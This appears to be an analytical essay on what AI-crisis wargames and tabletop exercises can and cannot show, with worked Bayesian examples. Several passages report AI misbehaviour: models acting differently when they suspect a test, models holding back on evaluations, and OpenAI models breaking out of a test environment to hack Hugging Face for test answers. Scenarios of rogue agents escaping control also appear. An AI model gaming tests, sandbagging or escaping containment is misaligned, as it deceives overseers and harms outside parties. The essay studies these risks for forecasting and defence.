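Suppose a model recommends an attack 30 per cent of the time when it takes a crisis to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60 per cent of games, the analysts will measure a rate of 12 per cent, and running a thousand more games will give about the same result. The rate may still be too low if they count only the games in which the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, because a model may suspect one without writing it down.

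Calibration is still easier here than for nuclear war. AI systems already give advice every day, so researchers with access to records of that advice could use games to forecast what a system will recommend, then score the forecasts against what it actually recommended.

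## Exercises about AI crises and what they can be cited for

AI can also be the subject of a game in which people make all the decisions. Since the late 2010s, research institutes, governments and AI companies have rehearsed crises in which an AI system escapes control, criminals misuse one, or countries race to build one. Few such crises have happened, so readers have few real cases to compare the results with and can easily mistake a vivid exercise for a forecast.

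### The main exercises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about a race to build advanced AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research capacity without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then resolves the moves together. Research leads step by step to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls a die to find out whether it is safe.

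Five of the 43 games were large ones held at conferences, and most of the others had 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The companies usually raced each other while assuring governments that they cared about safety, and governments reacted late. In quite a few games, the side that had fallen behind attacked the leader. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. No team held back a finished system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

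Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The three people who ran the games had also designed them and helped write the paper. Players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the games, so claims that something happened "often" or "usually" rest partly on memory.

RAND has run a series of shorter exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. In each two-hour run, ten to sixteen participants discuss what the US president should do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a cyber crisis called Robot Insurgency. The four runs had 50 participants; 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

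In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading worldwide. In all four runs, participants argued about who was responsible, because different culprits called for conflicting responses. They wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They asked for faster ways to trace an attack, backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to Beijing.

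Other scenarios in the series deal with biology and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025) summarises six runs in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI and an American company claims to have built it already. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. The participants' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning.

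RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the ministers' own government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. The second turn added an equally capable rival model with few safety constraints and open weights, which anyone could download, so the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring one, and their own experts to test models.

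The second turn in these exercises is written in advance, so strictly speaking they are tabletop exercises, not wargames. Intelligence Rising meets the definition of a wargame, although its designers call it a tabletop exercise.

The best-known use of games in an AI forecast is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 about how superhuman AI might arrive. *AI 2027* lists about 25 tabletop exercises among its inputs, along with trends and expert feedback, and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". According to its *About Us*, AI Futures Project has run its exercise over 30 times, with players who included AI researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. Each run takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can program better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with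 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately playing out how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Results that the designers put in

Some patterns in these exercises come from the rules or the scenario. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising so that, unless governments act early, companies race ahead and cause problems that governments must then deal with. They report that in most games the companies' progress outpaced governments' ability to plan. This is some evidence about how players behave, since the government players could have acted early and mostly didn't. But a reader can't tell from this result alone how much of it came from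 the players rather than the game's design.

The finding that no team held back a finished system looks stronger. If the facilitators offered the choice in 40 independent games, the 95 per cent upper limit for the rate of holding back would be about 7 per cent. However, teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn of a game with set conditions for winning. A team that held back on that turn had no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a real company would continue to operate. The same end-of-game problem affected nuclear use in the last round of SIGNAL.

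Players' opinions can also appear as results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in their games, American elections that replaced a Democrat with a Republican usually damaged trust between countries and tended to end badly for the world, while China acted fairly rationally. They also found that even American players had trouble switching between Democratic and Republican presidents, and that many players were much more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. The outcomes may therefore reflect what a group of mostly Western AI enthusiasts think of Republicans and the Chinese government.

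Running the games also affected the facilitators, who report that their concern about a race, and especially about a war over AI, grew significantly. Levine feared that vivid play would have this effect. The facilitators may still be right about the danger, but watching 43 games with similar rules and similar players is weaker evidence for it than it must have felt.

### Four statements

These statements come from reports on the exercises and from news coverage of the companies' rehearsals.

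| Statement | Kind of claim | Does the game support it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: in its exercise, "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" | Possibility demonstration | Yes, if the players and rules were credible |
| Smith and colleagues: participants wanted "mutually incompatible responses" depending on whom they blamed | Mechanism | Yes, for these participants |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues: failing to prevent the theft of AI secrets is "one of the most likely catalysts" of war late in an AI race | Likelihood | No |
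| AI leaders, in news coverage: a major incident caused by AI is inevitable within 6 to 12 months | Likelihood | No |

AI Futures Project also mentions that "a few" runs escalated to a third world war. That is a sensible way to describe a set of games, but a reader could easily turn it into a percentage. If three of thirty runs ended in world war, the 10 per cent would apply only to games that begin with the theft of a superhuman AI programmer.

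The statement from Smith and colleagues is the best supported of the four. Participants explained their reasoning, and the responses conflict regardless of how the exercise ended, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with the same emergency. The exercise doesn't show how often officials would blame the wrong party, since the scenario left out the culprit's identity to make participants discuss it.

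The claim about theft is harder to defend, because "most likely" compares theft with other causes of war, such as an accident or a misunderstood warning. Intelligence Rising gives every team a cyber power score and lets teams develop hacking tools, so theft is easy to attempt. A game with ambassadors and unreliable radar might have produced a different list of likely causes. The 43 games do support the more modest claim that a theft can wipe out a team's lead and that the sudden change can provoke attacks or a rush to deploy.

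*OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (The News International, 2026) reports that executives consider a "major" AI incident "inevitable". They may have good reasons for believing this, including knowledge of their own unreleased models. But a rehearsal of the aftermath can't be one of those reasons, because it assumes that the incident happens. The statement is also hard to score, because people would first have to agree on what counts as "major", for instance at least $1 billion in damage. Taken literally, "inevitable" means a probability of 100 per cent, which would get the worst possible Brier score if no such incident happened.

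Milder wording can also imply a likelihood. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI based on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because of "their increasing plausibility". A day of play can make a scenario feel more plausible to participants, but showing that it has become more plausible requires evidence from outside the game, such as advances in AI capabilities. The recommendation could still be right, because CIGI also cites the scale of the risks, and governments often prepare for unlikely disasters.

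CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an AI agent played the attacker in a crisis over Taiwan. The agent moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the data that people used to make decisions. CSIS writes that the exercise "revealed a theory of cyber coercion" that Beijing could use. That claim describes how coercion could work, which is useful to defenders because they can check whether anyone would notice corrupted data. Intelligence agencies would have to determine whether Beijing has any such plan.

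### How far a result should change a belief

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much someone should learn from a game. Write *H* for a claim about the world and *E* for what happened in the game. The probability of the claim after seeing the game is

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

P(*H*) is the probability before the game that the claim is true. P(*E* | *H*) is the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, and P(*E* | not *H*) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is strong evidence only if those two chances are very different.

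Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a government's officials would fail in a real AI crisis. The officials take part in an exercise and get confused. The analyst estimates that confusion appears in 90 per cent of games when officials would fail in reality, and in 70 per cent when they would cope. The new probability is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56 per cent.

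An afternoon of visible confusion raised the analyst's estimate by only 6 percentage points, because almost anyone would be confused by an unfamiliar emergency if they had two hours to discuss it without their staff, their files or the colleague who knows how the power grid works. A calm game is rarer, so it would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to 25 per cent.

Repeating an exercise with the same scenario adds less evidence than running independent exercises, because a badly written briefing would confuse every group. If officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France got confused in three independent exercises, the estimate would rise to 68 per cent. It should rise by less if all three exercises used the same scenario.

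Now suppose the officials discover during the game that nobody has the legal power to order a private data centre to shut down. Before the game, the analyst thought there was a 20 per cent chance of such a gap in the law. Players find the gap in 50 per cent of games when it exists, and wrongly think they have found one in 5 per cent of games when it doesn't. The new probability is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71 per cent.

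| | Confusion | Legal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the game | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the result if the claim is true | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of the result if the claim is false | 70% | 5% |
| Belief after the game | 56% | 71% |

Players are more likely to get confused than to find a legal gap, but finding a gap is much better evidence because players seldom report one that isn't there. The analyst can also replace the 71 per cent estimate with an answer by having a lawyer read the statute.

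Many remarks made after an exercise can be checked in the same way. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant who concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The remark is weak evidence about government planning, because officials may keep such plans secret and the participant may not have known about them, but it is a good reason to ask the responsible departments for their plans.

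Organisers could also learn more from confusion by estimating the 70 per cent instead of guessing it. They could base a second exercise on a crisis that the same government had handled well, change the names, and give it to similar officials. If those officials got confused just as often, the analyst could infer almost nothing from confusion in the AI exercise.

### Games that start after control is lost

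Every run of Robot Insurgency includes AI agents that nobody controls, because the designers wrote them into the second turn. They would appear whether the real chance of losing control of an AI were one in two or one in a million, so by Bayes' theorem their appearance isn't evidence about that chance. Someone who put it at 1 per cent before the game should still put it at 1 per cent after a thousand runs.

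Smith and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They chose the scenario because people regularly discuss loss of control as a serious and possibly very large risk, which is a good reason to prepare for it. As with an invasion of Taiwan, the overall risk is the probability that the crisis starts multiplied by the probability that it then ends badly, and the exercise bears only on the second probability.

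The exercise behind *AI 2027* likewise starts with a superhuman programmer in April 2027, so its runs can't show how likely one is by then. AI Futures Project based the early part of its scenario mainly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and didn't use the runs to estimate that likelihood. It later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Anyone who cites the exercise or the scenario's title as evidence that AGI will probably arrive in 2027 is claiming more than AI Futures Project did.

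Other games leave open whether humans lose control of the AI. The players don't train a real AI, so a rule, a die or a person has to decide whether the imaginary one is safe. Suppose a facilitator believes that an advanced AI has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe and sets the die accordingly. Over 43 games, about nine will end with an unsafe AI, though chance could easily make it four or thirteen. The share of bad endings then reflects the facilitator's opinion with random error added, so asking the facilitator would be quicker and more accurate.

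A game that starts earlier can still inform a forecast through its players' decisions. If company players nearly always cut safety work when a rival gets close, and real companies do too, a forecaster who thinks rushed systems are more dangerous should raise the estimated risk. The game offers some evidence of how players behave, but evidence that real companies behave the same way and that rushed systems are more dangerous must come from elsewhere.

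### Forecasting without base rates

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the share of similar cases in which the event happened. There is no record of similar cases for an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds, and the figures insiders quote are best guesses. AI Frontiers' *We don't need to wait for an AI disaster* likewise describes the lack of historical data as the core challenge of insuring AI risks.

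The best argument for using games in a forecast is that the forecaster has to use some method, and the usual alternatives are weakest where people react to one another. A trend in computing power may help a forecaster estimate when a company could build a very capable system, but not whether the company's government would then take it over or a rival government would attack. Those are decisions in a conflict between a few parties, and Green's role-players matched such decisions about twice as often as people who only thought about them. Playing a game may also bring up an outcome that the forecaster had overlooked.

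AI Futures Project begins its exercise in April 2027, which it regards as the last point in its scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because after that major governments will consider extreme moves. It compares its task to predicting a third world war, and argues that the attempt is worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to play out a war over Taiwan. It also believes that working through a whole scenario can reveal that a possibility is "more or less likely" than it had thought.

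But when there is no base rate, there is also no way to check the game. Green could compare role-plays with what nurses and football players had actually done, but no government has yet faced superintelligence, so there is nothing to compare a game about it with. The players in Green's studies could also draw on ordinary experience of bargaining over money, which may be a poor guide to bargaining over a machine more intelligent than any of the negotiators.

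Forecasters also risk counting the same opinion twice. An AI expert may help write a scenario, play in it and become more confident. A forecaster who then treats the expert's estimate and the game's result as separate evidence gives the expert's original belief double weight. AI Futures Project's current exercise starts inside a scenario that earlier exercises helped shape, so agreement between the exercise and the scenario wouldn't be independent confirmation.

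It will also be hard to judge the accuracy of the parts of *AI 2027* that came from wargames. By December 2026, people can compare the scenario's first two years with events, but *AI 2027* based those years mostly on trends. If they turn out to be accurate, that will be evidence for extrapolating trends rather than for wargaming. *AI 2027* also cites the success of a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, which was a written scenario rather than a wargame. That forecast got some important developments right and many other things wrong.

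It is perhaps most reasonable to break the forecast into parts, because at least one part usually has a base rate. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a government orders an AI company to shut down a system within a week of a serious incident. The forecaster might estimate 30 per cent from records of how quickly governments have grounded aircraft or withdrawn medicines. Suppose also that players in exercises give the order in 80 per cent of runs. Giving the exercises a fifth of the weight produces a forecast of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 per cent. That weight is a judgement, and it should stay small until somebody has scored a series of such exercises against real decisions.

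Organisers could start building that record now by asking players to forecast near-term events. For example, at the end of a spring 2026 exercise about an AI model breaking into an outside company, each player could have estimated how long the developer would take to notice. The organisers could have scored those estimates that summer.

### From possibility to observation

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after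 the FBI had been notified. Another model acted on real outside systems that month, during the UK AI Security Institute test that led to the investigation of Mythos 5.

Before these incidents, someone arguing that a model could attack an outside organisation without being told to might have cited an exercise. They can now cite the incidents, which are better evidence because no designer decided that they would happen. But the incidents replace only some of the exercises' assumptions with evidence.

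| Part of the Robot Insurgency scenario | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| AI agents attack outside systems on their own | Observed |
| Nobody realises at first who is responsible | Partly observed, since OpenAI reportedly didn't notice its own models' attack |
| The agents have no known motive | Different, since the models wanted test answers |
| The agents spread worldwide and take over factories | Not reported |
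| People die | Not reported |

The case also shows how a real event can differ from what designers imagine, since none of the exercises described above began with a model trying to cheat on a test. A designer who wants a plausible opening for the next exercise can now begin with a narrow goal and careless containment instead of inventing an ambitious rogue AI.

A few incidents don't establish a rate. If a public register recorded three comparable incidents in a year, and they occurred independently at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because models become more capable and companies change their tests after an embarrassment. Analysts would also need to know how many tests the companies ran, since three break-outs in ten tests would be a much higher rate per test than three in a thousand.

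Such records are scarce. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the most consequential gap in governing AI-assisted cyberattacks is the lack of evidence about actual misuse. Over the previous three years, most effort had gone into testing models' capabilities before release, while cross-border reporting on how attackers used them had lagged. Better reporting would gradually supply the base rates that forecasters lack. It would also let game designers check whether the attacks in their games resemble real ones.

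### Testing what the games suggest

The research cycle Perla described for navies can also work for AI, with evaluations replacing analysis and drills replacing exercises at sea. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In a drill, officials or engineers carry out the actual task, such as tracing an attack. For each suggestion in the table, the right-hand column gives a result that would count against it. Organisers should write that result down before they begin.

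| Suggestion from a game | Check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can't tell who launched an attack | Drill with staged attacks on a practice network | Analysts usually identify the source within a day |
| The government can't shut down vulnerable systems | Lawyers read the statute and engineers try it on one network | The law allows it and the shutdown works |
| AI agents can copy themselves from network to network | Evaluation on an isolated network | The best available models fail repeatedly |
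| Companies cut safety work when a rival is close | Comparison of past release decisions | Companies test for just as long after a rival's launch |
| Ministries can't coordinate without their normal systems | Drill without ordinary phones and email | Everyone needed joins a call within an hour |

The attack-tracing drill is an example of how much data a check might need. Testers could stage 20 attacks. An AI model would act alone in half of them, chosen at random, and people would direct it in the other half. Analysts who guessed would get 14 or more right about 6 per cent of the time and 15 or more about 2 per cent of the time, so they would need at least 15 correct answers to show, by the usual 5 per cent standard, that they could tell the difference.

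Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest repeating Robot Insurgency with participants who can quickly trace the attack, or with better-protected infrastructure, which would supply another part of the cycle. If RAND assigned groups to the versions at random and ran enough games, the comparison could show whether faster tracing changes what officials recommend. The drill would show whether faster tracing is achievable, which a government would also need to know before deciding whether to pay for it.

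Some exercises already include elements of a drill. The FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise about an AI-enabled attack in which participants joined from Poland or remotely from their home countries. They struggled to coordinate across time zones, and one observer remarked that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". Because the calls and delays were real, even though the attack was imaginary, the exercise provides more direct evidence about coordination than a discussion in a single room could, but only for one group on one occasion.

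In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the first joint exercise between government and industry about an attack on an AI system, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. American officials and companies could test this conclusion in a similar way, by giving half the response teams the ordinary playbook and half a new one, staging the same attack on a practice system, and timing how long each team takes to contain it.

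Evaluations also have weaknesses. A model's failure to copy itself is a result only for that model with those tools, and a successor may succeed a few months later. A model may also hold back when it recognises a test. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment that was supposed to contain the models, so anyone planning to study escaping agents on an isolated network should first have people try to break out of that network.
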